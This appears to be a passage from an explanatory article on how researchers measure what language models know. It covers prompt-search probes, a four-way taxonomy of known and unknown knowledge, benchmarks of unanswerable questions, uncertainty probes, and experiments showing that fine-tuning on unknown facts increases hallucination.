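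Yin and colleagues also showed a model complete statements and asked whether each was true. LLaMA2 answered "true" to 30% of the statements about organisms that do not exist. Calling a statement true is evidently a much weaker sign of knowledge than producing the answer.

### Finding an answer or planting it

A search that aims at a particular answer might push the model into saying it. *AutoPrompt* (2020), an earlier method, also searched automatically for prompts that draw out facts, and its developers also described the result as a lower bound on what a model "knows". Yin and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, which contains false claims such as that Adobe created IBM Connections. When AutoPrompt added five freely chosen tokens to each question, the models produced between 33% and 92% of the false answers.

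With the penalty for drift in meaning, the new search elicited only 3% to 5%, very little more than the 3% to 4% from trying all the hand-written wordings. On ALCUNA, a set of questions about invented organisms, the search elicited none of the made-up answers. These controls are good evidence that the search cannot force a model to say whatever the tester wants.

The CounterFact and ALCUNA tests are weaker evidence that the search doesn't hint at answers. The search changed "Isatis tinctoria is a source of" to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye", and the model answered "indigo". Yin and colleagues present this as giving the model room to reason, but the new prompt also reveals that the answer is a dye. A model that knew nothing about the plant might guess indigo, since it is one of the best-known natural dyes. CounterFact can't detect this kind of help because its target answers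 are false. An accurate hint about IBM Connections would lead the model towards IBM and away from the false target, Adobe. The ALCUNA answers, such as a body length of 8.1 cm, are nearly impossible to hint at without stating them. A better control would use true facts from after the model's training, because the search could find accurate hints for them but the model couldn't have stored the answers.

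Three students compared original and optimised prompts for 200 ParaRel questions. They judged the meaning unchanged in 80.5% of cases for GPT-2, 83.3% for LLaMA2 and 86.2% for Vicuna. Their instructions let them overlook bad grammar and harmless gibberish. If the meaning had also changed in 16.7% of LLaMA2's successes, and those were not counted, its score would drop from 71% to about 59%, only slightly above the 55% from hand-written wordings.

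Results on MMLU, a set of exam questions that Yin and colleagues turned into fill-in-the-blank items, also call for caution. GPT-2 scored 29% on human ageing, while GPT-J, LLaMA2, Vicuna and Mistral all scored below 10%. It's hard to believe that the smallest and oldest model knew three times as much about ageing as the others. Some feature of the questions or the search probably produced the result.

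Lucky guesses are a problem even without an optimiser, because models do not guess at random. For native languages in LAMA, more than half of the correct answers are "French", so a model could do well by always giving that answer. This weakens Faghih and colleagues' argument that one correct answer in any wording is strong evidence of knowledge, which relies on the fact that a model naming a city at random would almost never be right. Repeated attempts also make a lucky guess more likely. If a model with no knowledge of a fact had a 10% chance of guessing it in each wording, and the guesses were independent, it would succeed at least once in ten wordings 65% of the time. Guesses in similar wordings are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a rule that accepts any single success still needs some correction for chance.

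### Why ignorance cannot be certified

A tester can never establish that a fact is unanswerable under this definition, because the model must fail on every wording in Q_k and the tester has only a finite subset, Q̂_k. An untested wording might still succeed. A gradient search has the same limitation, because it moves from one starting question to nearby prompts and can miss a successful one elsewhere.

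A tester can show statistically that successful wordings are rare in a given pool, but not that there are none. Suppose the tester draws n wordings at random from the pool and the model fails on all of them. With 95% confidence, the model would succeed on at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of the pool, which is 31% after eight failures and 3% after a hundred. Results from a pool of polite English questions are weak evidence about how the model would respond to prompts like "The early item of source code is a simple".

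The prompt-agnostic class is just as provisional. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses one model to rewrite questions so that another model fails, without changing the meaning or the correct answer. The instructions for the rewriting model suggest double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Someone who looks hard enough may find a confusing but legitimate wording for almost any fact, and then nearly everything the model knows would be prompt-sensitive. To keep the classes useful, testers have to say which wordings count. A company that builds a medical chatbot might include the misspelt and rambling questions that patients actually send, and leave out legal archaisms.

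If a tester wrongly calls a fact unanswerable, the developer may pay to train the model on it unnecessarily. Wrongly calling a fact prompt-agnostic may lead users to rely on answers that change when they rephrase the question. Yin and colleagues' boundary doesn't help with the second problem, because it groups facts the model answers correctly in only one odd wording with facts it answers correctly in every wording. They acknowledge this and leave the differences among prompt-sensitive facts to later work.

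### Generating questions on both sides of the line

The methods described so far start from a list of facts with known answers. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, instead generate the questions with a program that uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. GLM-4-9B writes the questions, and a smaller, older model, such as ChatGLM3-6B or LLaMA 7B-Chat, answers them.

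The program judges each answer by its entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens:

E = −Σ_w P(w) log P(w).

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The reward for each new question is |E_previous − E_current|, the size of the change in entropy since the last answer. Wang and Lu expect large changes near the knowledge boundary, so the reward should steer the program toward it. The program usually picks the question with the highest expected reward, but sometimes picks one at random so that it doesn't get stuck on a familiar topic.

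In more than 2,000 answers, entropy clustered at low and high values. Wang and Lu class a question as within the boundary if its entropy is at most 40 and beyond it if at least 170. About 20% of questions fell in between. The program took longer than human experts to reach questions with low entropy. Questions picked at random from a popular science book did not reach low entropy in 50 rounds.

Wang and Lu also tested entropy on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions written by people. They scored each method by averaging the accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable ones it flagged. Entropy scored 67% to 70%, and none of the seven other methods exceeded about 63%. Models performed similarly on the generated questions and on one of the human-written sets.

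The sample questions suggest that the program's boundary does not separate what the model knows from what it doesn't, as intended. "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" had an entropy of 206, and "Are there limits to human creativity?" had 211, so both count as beyond the model's knowledge. But a model could answer the telemedicine question well in hundreds of ways, which would raise the entropy even if it knew the subject. Longer answers probably raise it too. Each token chosen from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 adds at most 15 bits, so a value of 206 must be a sum over many tokens, and an essay will have a higher total than a name.

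Low entropy does not prove knowledge either. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" scored 27 and counts as within the boundary, although Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties. The program has no answer key and does not try other wordings of a question. It treats confidence as knowledge, so a model that was wrongly certain that Oasis made their debut at King Tut's would count as knowing where they first played.

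## Four types of knowledge, and questions nobody can answer

Nobody knows which stock will do best over the next ten years, so a tester has no correct answer to compare with a model's reply. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* adds a fourth type, for questions like this, to the three-way split based on wordings. The paper appeared in December 2024 and then at the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

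### Three boundaries and four types

In the survey, Q_k is a set of pairs (q, a), each a wording with its correct answer, and Q̂_k is again the tested subset. The survey draws three boundaries, each inside the next:

- The **outward boundary** contains the facts that the model gets right in every tested wording.
- The **parametric boundary** contains the facts that the model would get right in at least one possible wording, tested or not.
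- The **universal boundary** contains everything that people know and can express in text as questions and answers.

These boundaries divide knowledge into four types: prompt-agnostic known knowledge (PAK), prompt-sensitive known knowledge (PSK), model-specific unknown knowledge (MSU) and model-agnostic unknown knowledge (MAU). In the formulas, K is the set of everything people know, θ is the model, and ε is again the probability threshold.

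PAK = {k ∈ K : P_θ(a | q) > ε for all (q, a) ∈ Q̂_k}

PSK = {k ∈ K : P_θ(a | q) > ε for some (q, a) ∈ Q_k, and P_θ(a | q) < ε for some (q, a) ∈ Q̂_k}

MSU = {k ∈ K : P_θ(a | q) < ε for all (q, a) ∈ Q_k}

MAU = {k ∈ K : Q_k = ∅}

The survey links each type except PAK to a kind of bad behaviour.

| Type | In words | Example question | Behaviour linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAK | The model passes every tested wording | What is the capital of France? | None |
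| PSK | Some wording works, but a tested one fails | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | False answers when the prompt contains false or irrelevant material |
| MSU | People know the answer, but no wording gets it from the model | When is Kalai's birthday? | Invented or outdated facts, stated with confidence |
| MAU | Nobody knows the answer | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? | Arbitrary answers to ambiguous questions, one-sided answers to controversial ones |

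The type depends on the model. The Oasis question is PSK for the imaginary model whose answer changes with the wording. DeepSeek-V3 got Kalai's birthday wrong in all three of its tries, and the birthday is MSU for that model if it would get the date wrong however the question was worded.

The survey calls the behaviour in the last row "truthful but undesired". The name is odd for a model that confidently picks the best stock of the next decade, because the pick will probably be wrong. It fits the survey's own examples better, because they concern ambiguity and controversy, where several answers may be defensible.

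Confusing MSU with MAU can mislead a user. If a chatbot answers the question about Kalai's birthday with "nobody knows", the user may give up on something a quick search would settle. According to the survey, existing methods for teaching models to refuse do not separate these two types.

### Which faults in the formulas are easy to repair

Read literally, the formulas classify the stock question as PAK and MSU as well as MAU. A statement about all members of an empty set is true, because no member can make it false. The stock question has no pairs, so the model passes all of its tested pairs, which satisfies PAK, and also fails all of its possible pairs, which satisfies MSU. The survey states in its text that Q_k is non-empty for MSU, but the formula omits this.

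A second fault is that the formula for MAU draws its members from K. K contains only what people know, while MAU is supposed to contain what people do not know, so the formula leaves MAU empty. A smaller fault is that a fact belongs to no type if it passes every tested wording but one and its probability on that one exactly equals ε.

All three faults are easy to repair. Let U be the set of all matters that someone could ask about, whether or not anyone knows the answer, and draw all four types from U:

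- PAK: Q̂_k is non-empty, and P_θ(a | q) > ε for all its pairs.
- PSK: P_θ(a | q) > ε for some pair in Q_k, and P_θ(a | q) ≤ ε for some pair in Q̂_k.
- MSU: Q_k is non-empty, and P_θ(a | q) ≤ ε for all its pairs.
- MAU: Q_k is empty.

Every tested fact now has exactly one type. A fact is PAK if the model answers correctly with every tested wording. If the model fails with at least one, the fact is PSK when some possible wording works and MSU when none does. An untested fact may have no type yet, which seems right.

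As in the three-way split, a fact classified as PAK can be reclassified as PSK if the model fails on another wording, whatever notation is used. A tester who tries only one wording will classify every fact the model answers correctly as PAK.

The last condition, an empty Q_k, has a deeper problem because Q_k can be empty for quite different reasons. People know how coffee smells, but they can't express that knowledge as a question with a checkable answer, so the formula classifies it as unknown to humanity. An unsolved problem in physics may have a correct answer that nobody has found. A question about someone's favourite colour has no correct answer until we say whose favourite we mean.

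### Why a question may have no answer

Two collections of questions show how varied this type is. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced SelfAware in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (This is not the Yin who led the search for the best wording.) They gathered 2,858 questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that all three annotators judged unanswerable. The annotators worked separately and could use search engines. The team then sorted a random 100 of these questions into five kinds. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to write 3,437 questions of six kinds for Known-Unknown Questions. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* lists both collections as tests of MAU.

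| Kind | Example | Share of SelfAware sample | Share of Known-Unknown Questions | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved | Are we alone in the universe? | 25% | 13% | A discovery |
| Future | What will be the fastest transport in 2050? | 15% | 19% | Waiting |
| Subjective | Would you rather visit space or the deep sea? | 27% | 20% | Saying whose view counts |
| Ambiguous or incomplete | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? | 10% | 17% | A missing detail |
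| False premise | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? | Not a category | 15% | Correcting the question |
| Philosophical | How come god was born from nothingness? | 23% | Not a category | Disputed |
| Counterfactual | What if the US had lost its war of independence? | Not a category | 17% | Disputed |

Only the unsolved and future questions are clear gaps in human knowledge. They make up 40% of the SelfAware sample and about 32% of Known-Unknown Questions. Anyone can easily answer the subjective question for themselves. Anyone with a scale can weigh a watermelon, but the question doesn't specify which one. More knowledge wouldn't help a model answer it, so the model should ask the user which watermelon they mean.

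A false premise is also a fault of the question, but a model needs knowledge to notice it. To reject the question about the Olympics, a model has to know that Detroit was never chosen. A model that lacks this fact may accept the premise and name another city, so its error comes from both the bad question and an ordinary gap in its knowledge.

Some of the labels are doubtful. SelfAware lists this problem under questions with too many variables: John earns 6 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding, and he spends 3 or 5 dollars a week, so how long will the money last? It will last eight weeks at 3 dollars a week and just under five weeks at 5 dollars. A model that gave both figures would have answered well, but the test requires it to express uncertainty.

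### What SelfAware measured in 2023

To test models, Yin and colleagues added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing collections, choosing those most similar to the unanswerable ones. A program then compared each reply with 16 stock phrases such as "It is impossible to know", and counted the reply as uncertain if part of it was close enough in meaning. The score was

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of questions flagged as uncertain that really were unanswerable, and R (recall) is the share of unanswerable questions that the model flagged.

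Among 20 models, GPT-4 did best when given instructions but no examples, with an F1 score of 75.5% on 100 randomly chosen questions. Two volunteers averaged 84.9% on 100 questions in half an hour. Yin and colleagues concluded that people were clearly better at recognising the limits of their knowledge.

The two scores may not be comparable. The volunteers' recall was 78.26% and 76.81%, or 54/69 and 53/69. A random sample of 100 SelfAware questions should contain about 69 answerable and 31 unanswerable ones, so the volunteers' scores seem to measure how well they spotted answerable questions. If so, scoring them the way GPT-4 was scored would give them about 72% and 76%, and the difference would disappear.

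GPT-4 also got only 42.6% of the answerable questions right. Yin and colleagues had assumed that models knew the answers, because they are in Wikipedia, which developers use as training data. But a question that Wikipedia answers can still be MSU for a particular model. If GPT-4 admitted not knowing such an answer, the program counted this as a mistake, because the question was answerable. SelfAware therefore rewarded models for recognising questions that sound unanswerable, rather than for admitting gaps in their own knowledge.

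Results on the other collection also suggest that recognising such questions takes little knowledge. In tests by Amayuelas and colleagues, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.76, and a small chat model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.74. A 13-billion-parameter model from the same family scored only 0.55, but fine-tuning on the collection raised its score to 0.79, above GPT-4's. A few hundred training questions were enough for clear gains. So few examples can teach a model what unanswerable questions usually look like and how to reply to them, but can hardly teach it which facts it lacks.

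### Facts after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training text ends. Facts from after the cutoff are MSU, because people know them but the model can at best guess them. Before a football final, the winner's name is MAU. Once the match ends, it becomes MSU for every existing model. If a developer then trains a new model on the match reports, the name can become PSK or PAK for that model.

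Discoveries move items in the same way. Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of asking how gravity works before anyone had discovered it. SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions date from 2023, so a tester should check whether their unsolved questions are still unsolved before marking a definite answer wrong. But some questions about the future stay unanswerable. The fastest transport in 2050 will be known in 2050, but the best stock "in 10 years" will be just as uncertain if someone asks again then.

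*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* places every model inside the universal boundary, but also says that a model may have knowledge that humans lack. If a model solves an open problem, it can answer a question that no person can, at least until someone reads and checks the solution. Until then, the model's parametric boundary extends beyond the universal one.

The cutoff is also less sharp than a date suggests. The survey cites a finding that LLaMA2, whose training text ran to 2022, tended to answer with information from earlier years such as 2019, plausibly because the web contains more text about older facts than about recent changes. When a model gives an outdated answer, the newer fact can therefore still be PSK, if a prompt that mentions 2022 elicits it.

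### Newer tests of when not to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 collections that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It distinguishes six situations in which a model should abstain: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the information may be stale, the answer is subjective, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intent is unclear. A key detail is missing, for example, when someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight.

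Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly. A model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know, adding a caveat, asking for the missing detail or correcting the premise. "Leopards don't have wings" is a good reply to a question about how fast winged leopards fly, but a program that searches for phrases like "the answer is unknown" would probably miss it. They used a language model as the judge instead, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. They left out SelfAware because its questions aren't labeled by type. They also dropped the counterfactual items from Known-Unknown Questions, since speculating may be the best response to them.

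The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The best of the 20 models, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, averaged 71%, and GPT-4o averaged 69%. Results varied a lot between collections, from close to perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero for some models on medical questions whose patient details had been removed. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that questions with unknown answers are the only kind of unanswerable question that leading models handle well.

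*Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) found otherwise on a smaller sample from the same benchmark. Its models had trouble with unknown answers, scoring 64% to 72%, but did far worse when the context lacked a detail, scoring 17% to 42%. Incomplete questions were thus a serious weakness in both studies, even though they don't involve a gap in the model's knowledge.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. DeepSeek R1 Distill, a reasoning model built from Llama 3.3, abstained on 46% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3. A second reasoning model, s1.1, fell to 43% from the 71% of the Qwen model it was built from. Both gave more correct answers to answerable questions than the original models did. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail, or expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering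 the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to say when it is not.

Stale information makes it hard to label a question as answerable or unanswerable for many models at once. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of a regularly updated quiz, which lie on either side of the latest training cutoff among their models. If an answer had changed between the two versions, they counted the question as unanswerable. But a model trained on text up to the end of 2023 would also have missed anything that changed in the first nine months of 2024, and their benchmark counted those questions as answerable.

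All of these models are now old, and some newer ones handle bad premises better. According to The Stack's *claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's Claude models then began objecting to them more than 90% of the time, while GPT and Gemini models remained more likely to accept them.

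*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) used a stricter check. It gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain, and then removed the correct answers. Abstaining should then have been the right choice every time, but the models' abstention rates rose by only 5 percentage points on average. With the correct answers present, the rates had ranged from 0% to 63%. How often a model abstains is therefore a poor guide to whether it notices a problem with the question.

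### Bad questions and gaps in the model

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) separates whether anyone could answer a question from whether a given model can. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make this distinction themselves. Its benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions, including unanswerable ones from SelfAware. A model must either answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question has a single answer that is beyond the model. The right label therefore depends partly on the model, because "Model Uncertain" is the right reply to any answerable question that the model fails.

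Ren and colleagues gave each model a separate F1 score for each of the two labels. These are some of the scores on questions of knowledge, where the models had no search tools:

| Model | Recognising a faulty question | Recognising its own gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 |

All 18 models were better at recognising faulty questions than their own gaps on these tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 32%, but was worse than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 at recognising its own gaps. Good results on SelfAware or Known-Unknown Questions are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise MSU. The pattern was less regular on maths problems. The ordinary version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for recognising its own limits and the reasoning version scored 0.0, although the two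 were about equally accurate. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn to expect every problem to have a solution, and so classify the question as faulty when they fail to solve it.

The benchmark still needs a third label for questions that make sense but that nobody can answer yet. "Are we alone in the universe?" is a clear question with one true answer, which no model can give. "Model Uncertain" is a reasonable reply by the benchmark's own definitions, but the benchmark labels every unanswerable question taken from SelfAware "Data Uncertain".

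Models may also respond the same way to things that don't exist and things that rarely appear in their training data. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about invented concepts and found that their behaviour reliably predicted how they respond to rare real ones. If a model describes an imaginary beetle in detail, we should also distrust its description of an obscure real one.

### Lack of knowledge and inherent randomness

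Researchers in statistics and machine learning use an older division of uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing being predicted, and more training cannot remove it. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with sentences about a Swedish lake. Few continuations of "Vänern is the largest lake in" are right, so a model that spreads its probability over many words probably lacks the fact. A writer could continue "Vänern is" in many ways, so even a model that knew everything about the lake could not predict the next word.

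A small model's probabilities can look equally spread out in both cases. To tell them apart, Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth:

1. They ran both models on text that neither had seen in training, such as new Wikipedia articles, and picked tokens about which the small model was uncertain.
2. If the large model was confident about a token, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the large model was uncertain too, they labelled it aleatoric.
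3. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to predict these labels without access to the large model.

The small model was a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, and the large ones had 30 or 65 billion. Ahdritz and colleagues measured how often the probe ranked a randomly chosen epistemic token above a randomly chosen aleatoric one, where guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 93% to 94%. A baseline that used only the spread of the small model's probabilities scored 54%, because the test compared tokens with a similar spread. A probe trained on Wikipedia scored about 80% on computer code. The small model's activations therefore contain information about whether its uncertainty is the kind a larger model could resolve.

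These figures come from an easier version of the task, which left out tokens where the large model was only moderately sure. With those tokens included, the share of correct labels fell from about 85% to about 75% for the pair with the 65-billion-parameter model.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model. They put a possible continuation into the prompt as a hint and measured how readily the small model copied it, expecting more copying where the model lacked knowledge. This worked moderately well for LLaMA models, at 61% to 71%, but was close to guessing for Pythia models.

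The labels depend on what the larger model knows. If neither model has learned where a little-known band first played, both will be uncertain and the method will label their uncertainty aleatoric, even though the band's fans know the answer and a better model could learn it. The method therefore cannot separate MSU from inherent randomness when the larger model has the same gap, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge in more general terms.

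The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also doesn't line up with the four types. Not knowing whether we are alone in the universe is epistemic, because there is a fact to find out, but the question is MAU, not MSU. The watermelon question is closer to the aleatoric case, since different melons have different weights. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* lists such ambiguous questions under MAU, outside all three boundaries, but assigns the uncertainty they cause to the gap between the outward and parametric boundaries, where PSK belongs. These placements conflict, because the same question can't belong in both. If the user meant a particular melon and its weight is on the label, adding that detail creates a new question with an answer, and a tester can only check the model's knowledge on that new question.

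## Degrees of knowledge, and what training on unknown facts does

Prompt-sensitive known knowledge includes both facts that a model gets right in 99 wordings out of 100 and facts that it gets right in only one unusual wording. Some researchers therefore measure knowledge by how often a model answers correctly when asked about a fact many times, rather than drawing a sharp line between known and unknown. *HACK* (2025) used six answers per question and found that most questions got either six right answers or none. The models were wrong all six times on about 30% of the questions in TriviaQA and about 62% of those in Natural Questions.

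### Four categories from 170 answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied whether training a model on facts it doesn't know makes it worse at using the facts it already knows. They devised SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to sort facts by how well a model knows them.

P_Correct(q, a; M, T) is the estimated probability that model M, at temperature T, answers question q with the correct answer a. A model that has only been pretrained may not respond to a question with a short answer, so each prompt starts with four solved examples of the same kind of question. The choice of examples can change the answer, so Gekhman and colleagues used ten different sets. For each set, they took one greedy answer (T = 0) and 16 sampled answers at T = 0.5, giving 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per fact.

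| Category | Condition | In counts | Example from their data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 1 | All greedy answers right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < P_Correct(T = 0) < 1 | Some greedy answers right, some wrong | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 0 and P_Correct(T > 0) > 0 | No greedy answer right, at least one sampled answer right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
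| Unknown | P_Correct(T ≥ 0) = 0 | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The first three categories together count as Known. Now take an invented singer, Mara Quill, and suppose a model answers three questions about her with these results:

| Fact | Greedy answers right | Sampled answers right | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Hull | 1 of 10 | 6 of 160 | MaybeKnown |
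| She plays folk | 0 of 10 | 58 of 160 | WeaklyKnown |
| Her label is Harbour Lane | 0 of 10 | 0 of 160 | Unknown |

The model names her genre correctly in 36% of samples and her birthplace in only 4%, but the genre is in the lower category. This can happen if the model always assigns "pop" a slightly higher probability than "folk". The four categories are not strictly ordered by how often sampled answers are correct, because greedy answers are considered first.

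SliCK varies the few-shot examples in the prompt but not the wording of the question, so a fact it labels HighlyKnown may still be prompt-sensitive.

### How learning new facts damages old ones

Gekhman and colleagues ran their experiment on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short template questions such as "Where was [E] born?". Of the 81,700 training questions they sorted, 24% were HighlyKnown, 25% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 34% Unknown. These shares varied widely by type of question. For example, 53% of the birthplace questions were Unknown, compared with 5% of the questions that asked "Which country is [E] located in?".

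They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of Unknown questions from 0 to 100% across sets while keeping the mix of question types the same. Each run lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the data, after which the model could reproduce every training answer. The people, places and works in the test questions did not appear in the training questions, so the model had to answer the test from what it had learned in pretraining.

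The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest. Raising the share of Unknown examples lowered test accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, and by up to 6 points on seven kinds of question absent from the training.

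A set with more Unknown examples also has fewer Known ones, which alone could explain the drop. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained on what was left. The deletion made almost no difference when they stopped training at the best epoch, but after 50 epochs the models trained without Unknown examples did clearly better. This means that Unknown examples do almost no harm until the model learns them.

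A simple equation describes the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · N_kn / |D| − 8.3 · N_unk / |D|

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). If half the set is Unknown, learning all of it should lower accuracy by about 8.3 × 0.5 ≈ 4 points. In the run itself, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% at the end.

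Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that aren't based on what it knows. This would explain why training on where places are located can cause errors about who founded a company. But the model might also have forgotten facts it knew before. The researchers counted both kinds of error as hallucination and left distinguishing them to later work.

### Why partly known facts make good training data

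Gekhman and colleagues compared the four categories of facts as training material by training the model on each category separately and on a natural mix of all four. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent.

| Training facts | All test facts, best epoch | All test facts, after 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test facts, after 50 epochs | MaybeKnown test facts, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
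| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best overall result. It made the model much more accurate on other MaybeKnown facts and barely reduced its accuracy on HighlyKnown ones. The natural mix did just as well at the best epoch, so a training set may only need to contain some MaybeKnown facts. After 50 epochs on Unknown facts alone, the model failed on 44% of the HighlyKnown test facts. Before this training, it had answered all of them correctly with every set of examples in the prompt.

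This experiment used a single model, but Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in Llama models. They sorted facts into five bands based only on how often the model completed them correctly, using 21 templates and 10 samples from each at temperature 0.7. Llama-3-8B averaged 45% across the bands after training on 1,920 facts that it had never completed correctly, and 58% after training on the same number of facts that it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time. The models did best with only 240 training examples, regardless of which band the examples came from.

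### Checking the Unknown label

Nobody has an independent record of what PaLM 2-S knows, so Gekhman and colleagues checked their Unknown label by testing the model after fine-tuning. A model that lacks a fact should still get it wrong after fine-tuning on other facts. In all the runs in the table above, accuracy on Unknown test facts was at most 3.2%.

Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with a label based on the model's own judgement. They showed the model a question with the correct answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true", and they called a fact unknown if P(True) fell below a threshold. They tried every possible threshold and tested the fine-tuned model on the facts labelled unknown. When the two methods labelled equally many facts unknown, the model correctly answered far more of those picked by P(True) than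 of those picked by SliCK. SliCK's label became less reliable with fewer than ten sets of examples.

This comparison, which they call preliminary, somewhat favours SliCK because it judges both labels by whether the model later produces the answer. SliCK also counts produced answers, whereas P(True) measures whether the model accepts an answer it is shown. A model can recognise a right answer without producing it. For example, *Inside-Out* (2025) reports right answers that never came up in 1,000 attempts, although the model's internal scores ranked them above every wrong answer.

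### Forgetting, and how self-distillation limits it

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the errors as forgetting, and borrow a remedy from research on models that must learn one task after another. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They applied SliCK with 20 sets of three solved examples and found these shares in a sample of 3,530 questions:

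| Question about | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a place | 41.3% | 44.3% | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Capital | 50.7% | 9.3% | 4.4% | 35.6% |
| Language of a work | 42.0% | 45.4% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Country of origin of a work | 51.1% | 32.5% | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| All four | 46.6% | 32.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% |

Almost half of these facts are HighlyKnown, compared with a quarter for PaLM 2-S. This doesn't mean that the small Qwen model knows more, because Kaplan and colleagues kept only question types for which at least 30% of facts were HighlyKnown. For capitals, which both studies included, 36% of facts were Unknown to Qwen and only 8% to PaLM 2-S.

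They trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format and got 93% of the held-out facts right. As it then learned the Unknown facts, this figure fell by about 15 points.

Self-distillation adds a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the format.
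2. Freeze a copy of it, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on the full set, with the loss L = L_task + λ · L_distill.

L_task is the usual next-token prediction loss. L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary have moved from the teacher's. It is proportional to the average of Σ_v p_teacher(v) · log(p_teacher(v) / p_model(v)) over the tokens of the training text, with both sets of probabilities computed at temperature 0.5. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1. The model forgot more with smaller values and learned new facts more slowly with larger ones.

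| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on known facts only | None in the training set | 96% |
| Ordinary, on known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| Changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | 93% | 91% |

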